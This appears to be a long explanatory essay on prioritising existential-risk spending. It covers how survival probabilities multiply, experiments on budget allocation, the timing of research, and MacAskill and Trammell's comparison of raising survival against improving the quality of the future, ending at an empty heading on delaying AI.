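Alexandrie and Eden also describe a way to enlarge the population directly. A donor saves a life with malaria nets for about $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital, so that the extra person does not lower anyone's wages. If this permanently raises the population by one part in 8 billion, and 10²⁴ people are still to come, each $100 adds about 275 billion lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic prevention.

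They warn against taking the number literally, because it assumes their model of family size holds forever. The gain would also vanish if land, energy or living space ever limited the population, because one more person today would not raise that limit. The estimate of 10²⁴ future people is based on how many people the planets and stars could support, and the calculation leaves out limits of this kind.

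## Dividing effort between several risks and several dates

Humanity survives a century only if it survives every danger that arises during it. When the dangers are independent, meaning that escaping one doesn't change the chance of escaping another, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each. This rule affects how to divide a budget between risks. The dates matter too, because a danger that arrives early leaves less time to work on it.

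### Multiplying the chances of survival

Suppose three independent disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%. The chances of avoiding them are 2%, 9% and 43%, so the chance of avoiding all three is 0.02 × 0.09 × 0.43, or about 0.077%. Taking one percentage point off each risk in turn gives very different results:

| Change | Chance of surviving all three | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0774% | |
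| First risk falls from 98% to 97% | 0.1161% | 50% |
| Second risk falls from 91% to 90% | 0.0860% | 11% |
| Third risk falls from 57% to 56% | 0.0792% | 2% |

Reducing the largest risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving it from 2% to 3%. The overall chance of survival, which is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, therefore also rises by half. If S is the overall chance of survival and s is the chance of surviving one of the risks, a small improvement in s raises S at the rate S/s, which is highest for the risk with the lowest s.

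A small improvement against a large risk can therefore be worth more than a big improvement against a smaller one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both, compared with 3.2% from doubling the 40% to 80%.

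These effects almost disappear when all the risks are small. For two risks, the chance of survival is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁r₂

If the risks are 2% and 1%, the last term is only 0.02%, so the overall chance of survival is almost exactly 100% minus the sum of the risks. Reducing the first risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.99 points, and reducing the second by one point raises it by 0.98. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If those chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the lower one raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than the same improvement in the higher one.

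Most published estimates of real risks are in this range. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, or about 17%. Fodor (2020), in a critical review, reports that Ord attributed about ten percentage points of this to artificial intelligence and three to engineered pandemics. If the risks are independent, cutting the AI risk by one point adds about 0.93 points to the overall chance of survival, and cutting the pandemic risk by one point adds about 0.86. That 8% difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how hard it would be to achieve either reduction. Fodor thinks Ord's figures are far too high, and lower figures would make the difference even smaller.

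### Dangers that tend to come together

Independence is a strong assumption. A war between great powers could lead to both a nuclear exchange and the release of an engineered disease. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes by critics of the book, Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated. He suggests testing a conclusion by assuming in turn that the risks are independent, that they occur together as often as possible, and that they occur together as seldom as possible. For two risks of 10% each, the test gives:

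| Assumption | Chance of surviving both | After removing one risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Never occur together | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Always occur together | 90% | 90% | none |

Adding up small risks is therefore safe only when they don't tend to occur together. In the last row, preventing one disaster achieves nothing because the other happens anyway, and the money would do more good if it were spent on tackling what causes both.

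Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that makes catastrophes more likely, and his main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if people knew such a war would not happen. That is 1.7 percentage points of his 17% total, more than he attributes to most of the specific dangers in the book. The figure is a personal judgment, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check it against.

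### The cheapest doubling

To divide a budget, we also need to know how much spending reduces each risk. Elga and colleagues assume that every dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount, a. They prove that the best division depends only on the ratio s/a for each risk, where s is the chance of surviving that risk before any money is spent on it. This ratio is the amount of money that would double that chance.

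Suppose spending a whole budget of $100 million on one of the three disasters above would add 5 percentage points to the chance of survival for the first, 15 for the second or 43 for the third. Doubling the chance of survival would then cost $40 million for the first ($100 million × 2/5), $60 million for the second and $100 million for the third.

The first $20 million should go to the first disaster, where a doubling is cheapest. This raises the chance of surviving it, so the next doubling costs $60 million, the same as for the second disaster. The remaining $80 million should be split equally between these two, which raises the cost of a further doubling to $100 million for each. In total, the first disaster gets $60 million, the second $40 million and the third nothing.

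Overall survival rises from 0.077% to 0.32%. An equal three-way split would raise it to 0.29%. Spending everything on the third disaster, where the money adds the most percentage points, would raise it to only 0.15%.

If the risks are small, the chance of surviving each one is already close to 100% and can't be doubled, but the same ratio still ranks the projects. Because these chances are nearly equal, the ranking depends almost entirely on a. A modest budget hardly changes the ratios, so all of it should go to the project that removes the most risk per dollar. The main reason to spread the money would be diminishing returns within each project, which this model leaves out.

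### How people divided $100 million

Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow the rule. In November 2023 they recruited 1,199 American adults online and analyzed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed a check question. Each participant played the director of an organization that fights existential risks, and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. The goal was to minimize the chance that any of the disasters would happen. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce it. Each worked through six problems from a set of 120.

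The participants spread the money too evenly. On a scale from 0 (all the money to a single project) to 1.10 (an equal split), their answers averaged 1.03, while the best answers averaged 0.83.

Participants also paid too little attention to how unlikely survival was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the participants' answers, with one weight for how much money helps and another for how low the chance of survival is. The weights were 2.39 and 0.97 for the participants' answers, and 2.98 and 3.63 for the best answers. Participants therefore gave the effect of money about 80% of its proper weight, but a low chance of survival only about 27%.

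A second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether the wording explained the poor results. One group of 797 people saw the same problems stated as the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is enough to work out the best division. Neither group did better, and the weight on low survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying number seems to have confused people, because 59% of those who saw it failed the check question, compared with about 34% of the others.

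The paper reports that average allocations did not differ between the three versions. The averages could not have differed, because three shares of one budget always average a third. The answers to each problem, which correlated at 0.83 or higher between versions, are better evidence that the versions gave similar results.

Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labeled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk, so that nobody has to multiply. That seems sensible, but the experiments provide little evidence about real policy. The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say policymakers should be tested too. The problems used chances of survival from 1% to 99% and stated that returns never diminish. When risks are small, ignoring the chance of survival makes very little difference, and when returns diminish, spreading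 money around is often right, so habits that were mistakes in the experiments could be good policy elsewhere.

### Spending in proportion to the risk

*The Precipice* offers a simpler rule for dividing the whole world's spending. If we have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, each should receive money in proportion to its share of the total risk. On Ord's estimates, the world would spend $10 on AI risk for every $3 on engineered pandemics.

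Ord credits Cotton-Barratt with the rule that spending should be proportional to risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in an exercise to find faults in the book, objects that Cotton-Barratt stated the rule only as a conjecture and that Ord gave no proof. But the rule follows quickly from logarithmic returns. Suppose that spending 1% more on any risk removes the same fraction of it. A dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget, so the risk it removes is proportional to r/W, where r is the size of the risk and W is current spending on it. The last dollar spent on each risk does equal good when r/W is the same for all of them, that is, when spending is proportional to risk.

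The critics' stronger objection is that some risks are probably easier to reduce. They argue that scientists understand pandemics fairly well and that much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody can describe precisely how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If a given percentage increase in spending removed twice as large a share of the pandemic risk, the best ratio would change from 10:3 to 10:6. Proportional spending is a fair starting point for somebody who knows nothing about tractability, but tractability can vary a hundredfold, so even rough knowledge of it could change the answer greatly.

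Ord advises individuals and small groups to concentrate on one risk rather than copy the ideal split. Their money is too little to change the returns noticeably, so all of it should go wherever the world's spending is furthest below the ideal.

### The next dollar on a problem of unknown difficulty

The argument about dates begins with Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem whose cost could lie anywhere between x and y, where the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). The slope of ln z is 1/z, so before anyone has started work, the chance that the dollar spent at z will be the one that succeeds is

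1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

If z dollars have already failed, this figure is too low, because it still counts the cases in which an earlier dollar would have succeeded. The chance of spending z without success is ln(y/z) ÷ ln(y/x). Dividing by it gives

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

With bounds of $1 million and $1 billion, the chance that the next $1 million after the first $10 million will succeed is about 1.4% when estimated at the start. Once the first $10 million has failed, that chance rises to about 2.2%. If $100 million has been spent without success, the next $1 million has about a 0.4% chance.

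Cotton-Barratt intends the model for problems that need solving only once, such as proving a theorem or building the first practical fusion reactor. It does not suit repetitive jobs like giving every child a laptop, whose cost is easy to estimate. As a rough test, the model applies if no tenfold range of costs has more than a 30% chance of containing the true cost. The bounds above narrowly fail this test, since each of the three tenfold ranges has a 33% chance.

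An analyst who knows even less might not be able to name an upper bound. Cotton-Barratt's alternative is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of needing more than z dollars falls as a power of z. After z dollars have failed, the chance that the next dollar succeeds is α/z, where α has to be estimated from experience with other problems. Under this distribution, the return falls tenfold as failed spending rises from $10 million to $100 million. With the $1 billion bound, it falls only fivefold, because the remaining range is narrower.

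Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. The correction suggested in the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* is to multiply the return by the chance that a solution exists. This chance should fall as attempts fail. If a problem with the bounds above had a 50% chance of being solvable at the start, the chance would be 25% after $100 million had been spent without success.

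When other people will keep working, the relevant z is total spending by the date when somebody needs the answer. An extra dollar today changes the outcome only if everyone's combined spending by then would otherwise have fallen just short of the amount needed.

### Why early dangers may deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applies this to dangers that arrive on an unknown date. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of arriving in 10 years and a 90% chance of arriving in 50. By the earlier date researchers will have done 1,000 person-years of work on it, and by the later date 20,000. If the two cases call for different research, the value of an extra person-year is proportional to

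- 10% ÷ 1,000 for research aimed at the early case
- 90% ÷ 20,000 for research aimed at the late case

The first figure is about 2.2 times the second because, although early arrival is a ninth as likely, researchers will have done only a twentieth as much work on it.

Different dates often call for different work. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change. A climate disaster within the next decade would probably come from some unforeseen feedback in the climate system, whereas a much later one could result from the steady accumulation of industrial emissions.

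Research that is equally useful whether the danger arrives in year 10 or year 50 is worth about 3.2 times as much now as it would be after year 10, because it counts toward the totals for both dates. Only work done before year 10 can help if the danger arrives then. If the danger arrives in year 50, an extra person-year raises the total from 20,000 to 20,001 whether somebody does it now or in year 40. The objection that early workers just take the easy tasks and leave the hard ones to later workers is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks being first is valuable in itself, but it doesn't account for the chance that the danger arrives early.

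The objection also fails if early work brings in more researchers, since the whole field then moves forward faster.

### Cotton-Barratt's estimate for AI

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared research for two cases, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The value of early-case research relative to late-case research is the product of three ratios: how likely the early case is compared with the late one, how relevant today's research is to each, and how much more work the late case will receive in total. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated these ratios and how much work people had already done on each case.

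| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, early ÷ late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the time it is needed, late ÷ early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, late ÷ early | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, research on the early case is worth about 3.3 times as much as research on the late one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). This assumes that today's work does not affect how much work other people do later.

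A second model assumes the opposite. The work already done in each field attracts more people, so the field grows exponentially, and raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher forever. Under logarithmic returns, that extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success at any date. A near deadline therefore no longer gives an advantage, which leaves only the question of how large a percentage one unit of work adds to each field. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the late case is about 50% more valuable than work on the early one.

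Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that the early case deserved more attention. The estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion, since multiplying the lowest ones in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. The models also treat the two kinds of research as separate, although a discovery about one case would often help with the other.

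Relying on the average amount of work can also understate the value of early work. Suppose researchers will do either 100 or 1,000 person-years of work before an early arrival, with equal odds. The average is 550, but the value of an extra person-year depends on the average of 1/100 and 1/1,000, which is about three times as high as 1/550. The chance that few people will work on the problem makes each additional researcher more valuable.

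The probability estimates now look dated, because many forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2015. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else changed, the first model's ratio would be 15 and the second's would be 3. The other ratios would also need new estimates, because each additional researcher adds less as a field grows.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for unlikely early dangers because they don't want to look foolish. If the chance of early arrival is 1%, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it will probably seem to have wasted them. But if researchers sound too confident about an early date, their field could lose credibility when the date passes, which would make it harder to recruit people to work on the more likely late case.

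### Research now or growth now

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave a strong reason to postpone research on specific dangers. People see distant threats poorly, so early researchers may pick the wrong danger, choose the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done later anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

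In the example of a danger that arrives in 10 or 50 years, general research done now was worth 3.2 times as much as research done after year 10. If poor foresight made early research only a tenth as useful, waiting would be worth about three times as much. The two options break even when early research is 31% as useful as later research. But foresight should be much better for a danger only 10 years away, so applying the same penalty to both cases undervalues early research.

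Other kinds of work are better done early. Ord discusses four considerations:

- Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, because people spend less time going in the wrong direction.
- Training and better organization pay off over all the years that follow.
- Raising money or recruiting people increases the work that others can do later. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of later work.
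- Some research has to proceed in stages, as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next, and extra people cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this one, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and turn to specific research later. He thought growth or better direction might be worth ten times as much early on as later. He allowed for some early research, partly to find out which dangers are credible and partly because a movement with no results would struggle to raise money. One commenter added that doing interesting research, instead of only talking about it, attracts people who want to do research rather than people who like to talk.

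Ord's advice depended on having decades to prepare. In one survey at the time, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes about 66 times as large in 30 years, if it doesn't run out of people to recruit, but only 4 times as large in 10. Money invested at a real return of 3% grows by 143% in 30 years and by 34% in 10. Having less time therefore weakens the case for growth and strengthens the case for doing the research at once.

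In January 2026, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research over the previous decade. Several commenters thought it should have. One argued that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, though he called the decade a marked success. None of them could observe what a decade of extra recruiting would have produced, or which research it would have displaced.

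## Raising the chance of survival or the quality of what survives

Money that could reduce the risk of catastrophe could instead make the future better if humanity survives, as Ord's enhancements would. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell compare these two uses in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought. They estimate that the quality of the future has far more room for improvement than the chance of survival, but is also much harder to change.

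### A model with two numbers

The model treats the expected value of the future as a product:

EV ≈ S × F

S stands for Surviving and F for Flourishing. The definitions build on one another:

- The value of a future is the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Total extinction has a value of zero.
- The *best feasible future* has a value of 100%. It lies at the 99.99th percentile of the analyst's forecast, so the analyst sees only a 1-in-10,000 chance of anything better.
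- A future is near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.
- S is the chance that nothing happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a near-zero future.
- F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such an event both in this century and in later ones.

A full formula would also include the chance of surviving later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell leave it out because they assume nobody can affect it today. A high risk in later centuries would therefore shrink the value of raising S and of raising F in the same proportion.

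Survival in this sense requires more than people staying alive. If an artificial intelligence took control, kept some humans as we keep giant pandas and did nothing else of value, humanity would not count as having survived. A human coup that left the future with 5% of its potential would count as survival with a low F. MacAskill and Trammell admit this boundary can seem odd but could not find a better one.

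### Why one point of F equals eight points of S

Suppose that S is 80% and F is 10%. The expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, eight times as much. Raising F has the larger effect because it improves the future in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, whereas raising S adds only one percentage point to the chance of a future with 10% of its potential value.

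Percentage points may not be a fair unit, since F has 90 points left to gain and S has only 20. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal percentage cuts in the two shortfalls, which is how the formula for scale, tractability and neglectedness measures progress. Cutting the shortfall of S by 1% raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002. Cutting the shortfall of F by 1% raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

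[S × (1 − F)] ÷ [F × (1 − S)]

The same is true of solving each problem completely. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), removing all the risk would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making a surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

| S | F | Value of one point of F, in points of S | Value of a 1% cut in the shortfall of F, relative to the same cut for S |
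|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell regard this whole range as reasonable and settle on a scale about 100 times larger for F than for S. The values in the last column vary by a factor of about 5,000, so the comparison depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure.

### How good the future would be anyway

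The argument for an F as low as 10% is that many things have to go right at once, so a future free of war, poverty and disease could still lose most of its possible value. A civilization could treat humans well but mistreat conscious computers, or it could settle other galaxies and use them for something worthless. If the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, and each averages 63% of its best possible level, F is about 10%.

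This reasoning sets no limit on the number of factors, so it can lead to extreme conclusions. With 200 factors that average 80% each, F would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that work on F would then be astronomically more important than work on S, even if raising F were extremely difficult. The post also objects that some factors could be negative, for instance if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If it were negative, raising S would do harm, but raising F would still do good.

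F also depends on whether value keeps growing with resources. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill imagines a large, happy and peaceful population that stays in the solar system for five billion years. Civilization could reach about 10²² stars, so if value is proportional to resources, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. It would then be better to accept almost certain extinction for a 1-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every star. MacAskill finds this conclusion very hard to believe, though he thinks the alternatives have serious problems too.

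If value levels off instead, a pleasant future might already achieve most of what is possible. If S were 80% and F were 90%, closing 1% of the gap between S and 100% would be worth 2.25 times as much as doing the same for F. Which kind of work is worth more in the model therefore depends on whether value levels off, which is a question in moral philosophy.

MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization if humans alone died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space if we didn't. Both possibilities make preventing human extinction less valuable than it seems, because somebody else might have used the same stars. The possibility of aliens also lowers F, since part of what an ordinary human future would contribute would happen anyway. If aliens would put half of the resources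 in our part of space to equally good use, F falls from 10% to roughly 7% or 8%. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that evolution would produce another species with a culture that accumulates knowledge as ours does.

### What a rescue reveals about the world

Trammell argued in 2018 that a project that prevents a catastrophe most likely does so in a world where catastrophe was likely. Such a world may be badly run in other ways, so its future may be worth less than average.

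MacAskill and Trammell give an example with two equally likely possibilities:

| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |

Suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we had not prevented it. The chance of living in a badly run world that faced a catastrophe was 0.5 × 38% = 19%, and the corresponding chance for a well-run world was 0.5 × 2% = 1%. The probability that the rescued world is badly run is therefore 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. Its expected value is

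0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

The rescue is worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the average F of 10%. Worlds that survive without help have an even higher average F of 12%, more than six times that of the rescued world, because about 61% of them are well run.

The size of the effect depends on the danger. The calculation assumes that the project removes the same share of the risk in both worlds, which means many more percentage points in the badly run one. But an asteroid's path doesn't depend on how well people govern themselves. If a project removed one percentage point of risk in each world, a rescue would be no evidence about which world it had saved, and F would stay at 10%. Preventing a nuclear war, by contrast, is more likely to save a world whose leaders start wars. By this argument, reducing the risk from asteroids is worth more than reducing the risk from war by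 the same amount.

Badly run worlds may also remain dangerous. If yearly risk tends to stay high once it is high, a world we save from one catastrophe is likely to have another soon. Such a world may even be more likely to contain suffering on an enormous scale, so saving it could do harm on some moral views.

The evidence could also favor a rescue. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computation can achieve with the best possible algorithms. If it can achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous quickly, but each computer could also eventually produce more of what is valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that a high limit and a low limit on what computation can achieve are equally likely. The risk is 30% and F is 15% if the limit is high, and the risk is 10% and F is 5% if it is low. If a successful rescue is evidence that raises the probability of a high limit from 50% to 75%, F rises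 from 10% to 12.5%.

MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, because they are unsure how closely the limit on algorithms is tied to risk or value. They see no similar reason to expect a low S in a world where somebody has raised F. Still, the fivefold reduction comes from invented numbers. If the risk were 15% in the well-run world and 25% in the badly run one, F after a rescue would fall only to about 7.8%.

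### Neglectedness and tractability nearly cancel

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that work on F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on S, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. If both figures are 30, they cancel. At the extremes, they favor F by a factor of 10 (100 ÷ 10) or S by the same factor (10 ÷ 100).

With a scale 100 times larger, these figures imply that an extra dollar does 10 to 1,000 times as much good spent on F as on S. Yet MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that F is "at least in the same ballpark" as S. Their caution is sensible because all three ratios are guesses, and the one for tractability is, by their account, the least certain.

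MacAskill and Trammell's argument about neglectedness starts from how much people want to stay alive. Very few people feel as strongly about what happens to distant stars. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, and at that rate Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower the chance of a disaster that would kill all of them by 0.1 percentage points. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they do expect spending to grow as the dangers become more obvious.

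Commenters in Tremlett's symposium doubt that the government's figure supports such a calculation. One points out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett adds that departments use the figure for much smaller trade-offs. The exact sum matters little, though, since even 1% of $1 trillion would be $10 billion.

A more important difficulty is that this public concern also makes the chance of survival easier to raise. Convincing people that a danger is real is probably easier than convincing them to care about something new. Some people may even resist efforts to improve the quality of what survives. For example, if conscious computers deserved rights, their owners would have a financial reason to deny it.

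A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or build shelters by itself, but rules about digital minds or outer space need laws and often treaties. Many of these problems will arise only after AI has become very advanced, so early work on them may turn out to be irrelevant, and AI systems may later do most of it anyway. New fields also take years to develop. MacAskill and Trammell therefore think work on the most neglected parts of F looks better if AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is at least three years away.

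A decade ago, AI takeover and engineered diseases seemed nearly impossible to work on. In AI safety, hardly anyone outside two small institutes offered jobs or needed donations. Dozens of organizations now work to reduce these risks. This history gives MacAskill and Trammell, who were once skeptical themselves, some hope. They expect that research and new organizations could make F more tractable in the same way. People could also start with small versions of large problems. For instance, rules about who may mine asteroids could set a precedent for dividing up other solar systems.

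This is weaker evidence than it seems. A growing number of organizations shows that a field can absorb money and people, not that the field has lowered the risk. The sample is also only two fields, which MacAskill and Trammell chose knowing that both had grown.

### Manheim's objection and the replies

David Manheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that improving the quality of the future is far less tractable than raising the chance of survival. We know the most likely sources of existential risk and have at least some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them. But the futures that could follow survival are too many and too complex to forecast over centuries. Most actions would help in some of these futures and do harm in others, and we don't know which futures are more likely. History also provides very little evidence about how to guide a civilization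 for thousands of years.

Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms reduces its expected value but does not necessarily make it worthless. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of raising F by one point and a 40% chance of lowering it by one point. The expected gain is 0.2 points of F, which is worth 1.6 points of S when S is 80% and F is 10%. The project would be worth as much as a one-point rise in S if its chance of helping were about 56%. But if Manheim is right that we cannot do better than guess, the chance is 50% and the project has an expected value of zero.

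Replies to the post try to show that such confidence is possible:

- Nick Laing largely agrees with Manheim but lists deliberate changes that improved the future, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on poison gas. Their supporters changed laws and customs in their own time.
- Derek Shiller argues that technology will help people design institutions that last. Earlier institutions drifted from their goals because people vary and outside events interfere.
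- Tyler John argues that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and that these agents would then determine what happens in a predictable way.
- Maxime Riché says that making AI safe also improves the future, so much of the work on F is the same as the work on S and cannot be less tractable.

Laing's examples are the best evidence that people can deliberately make the world better, but even the oldest has lasted only a couple of centuries. They support ordinary reform more than attempts to plan the distant future. Manheim replies to John that giving powerful agents the right goals is the main problem in AI safety, which most people consider part of preventing existential risk. Manheim expects such agents to cause human extinction unless there is much more progress. This reply is persuasive about how hard the problem is, but it supports Riché's point that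 the same work can both raise the chance of survival and improve what survives.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly objects that MacAskill gives good reasons to think events this century could have permanent effects, but no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, a treaty on outer space might prevent a better one that people could write later with the help of advanced AI. Immortal rulers might become tyrants or grow wiser than any mortal ruler.

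One answer is to make early decisions temporary. Forethought recommends treaties that expire unless governments renew them, particularly on AI rights and the use of space. Intelsat, an international satellite organization, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Countries need less confidence about what is best to agree to a temporary treaty, though they may spend heavily on gaining influence before the renewal date.

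### Lasting outcomes between the extremes

If every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, only the chance of reaching the good group would matter. Bostrom's rule of thumb, called Maxipok, is to maximize the chance of any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule by dividing the effect of an action into two parts:

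ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x means "with the action" and b means "without it". The first part is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the gain from a better future.

Suppose that terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A powerful world government would remove the risk, but it would also make every future year 5% worse through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If K is 1 without the government, the change is

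(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following maxipok means creating the world government even though it lowers the expected value of the future. Creating it would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

In defense, Bostrom argues that futures may fall into two fairly distinct groups, partly because any sufficiently good civilization might eventually become close to ideal. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. People with different values might also divide up space. If one group made the best possible use of its resources and the others produced almost nothing of value, the value of the future would depend on that group's share. Raising the share from 10% to 11% would raise F by one point without preventing any catastrophe.

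That example also shows why some people distrust such work. In Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John offers the deliberately cynical simplification that attempts to change humanity's long-term direction are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. A larger share for one group would leave less for others, and each group would probably believe its own values were best.

Improvements must also last. Mogensen objects that extinction is permanent, while changes in values and institutions tend to fade unless something locks them in. Forethought describes two ways in which this could happen soon:

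- People could give AGI systems the task of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, these systems could make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places and check later versions against the originals.
- Groups that settle other star systems might be able to hold them against much stronger attackers because of the enormous distances. The first division of space could then last indefinitely.

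Events before lock-in could influence both the chance of survival and the quality of what survives. A dictator who seized power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and if AGI arrived during those 20 years, the dictatorship could become permanent. A change that would normally fade could therefore matter if it lasted until lock-in.

MacAskill considers lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely than extinction", while Mogensen's instinct is that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill defines extinction narrowly, as reaching a point after which all intelligent life from Earth must die out, and he puts the chance of this happening this century at 1% to 5%. Lock-in could therefore be more likely than extinction and still be improbable.

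With S at 80% and F at 10%, a project that raises F by one point is worth as much as a one-point rise in S if its effect has a 12.5% chance of lasting. Uncertainty about whether the project helps or harms lowers its expected value further. If it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, and its effect has a 50% chance of lasting, the expected gain is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.1 points of F, which is worth only 0.8 points of S.

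### The Existential Choices debate

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated and voted on this question during Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025. They considered whether an additional person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive.

The vote is a poor measure of opinion because the organizers defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth. Under this definition, an AI that killed every human but built its own civilization would not have caused extinction. Most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving the future, though in MacAskill and Trammell's model much of it raises S. MacAskill warned at the start that the definition would confuse people. One voter, William Kiely, said he had ignored it and agreed with the statement. Others disagreed with the statement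 because they considered AI safety the most important work.

Many comments in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) are about tractability. Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Bella favored work on extinction because it seemed more tractable. zdgroff suspected that the difference in tractability was not very large and named political decisions about digital minds as a promising area. Shiller thought that ordinary self-interest would already motivate people to prevent extinction, while few were thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future.

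Tremlett also had a moral reason for caution. Plans for the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, and many more moral views support preventing extinction than support any particular plan. Several voters disagreed even with preventing extinction, because they expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

Estimates of the danger also varied widely. In the symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth will die out this century well below 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that AI will wipe out all life on Earth at about 90% unless governments stop its development. If S is 99% and F is 10%, closing 1% of the gap between F and 100% is worth 891 times as much as doing the same for S. If S is also 10%, the two are worth the same.

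Some participants in the debate week thought the choice itself was misleading. Owen Cotton-Barratt noted that much work affects both survival and the quality of the future. Another argued that few projects differ predictably in this respect, so settling the question would not change what most people should fund.

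## Delaying advanced AI: comparing policies on one forecast

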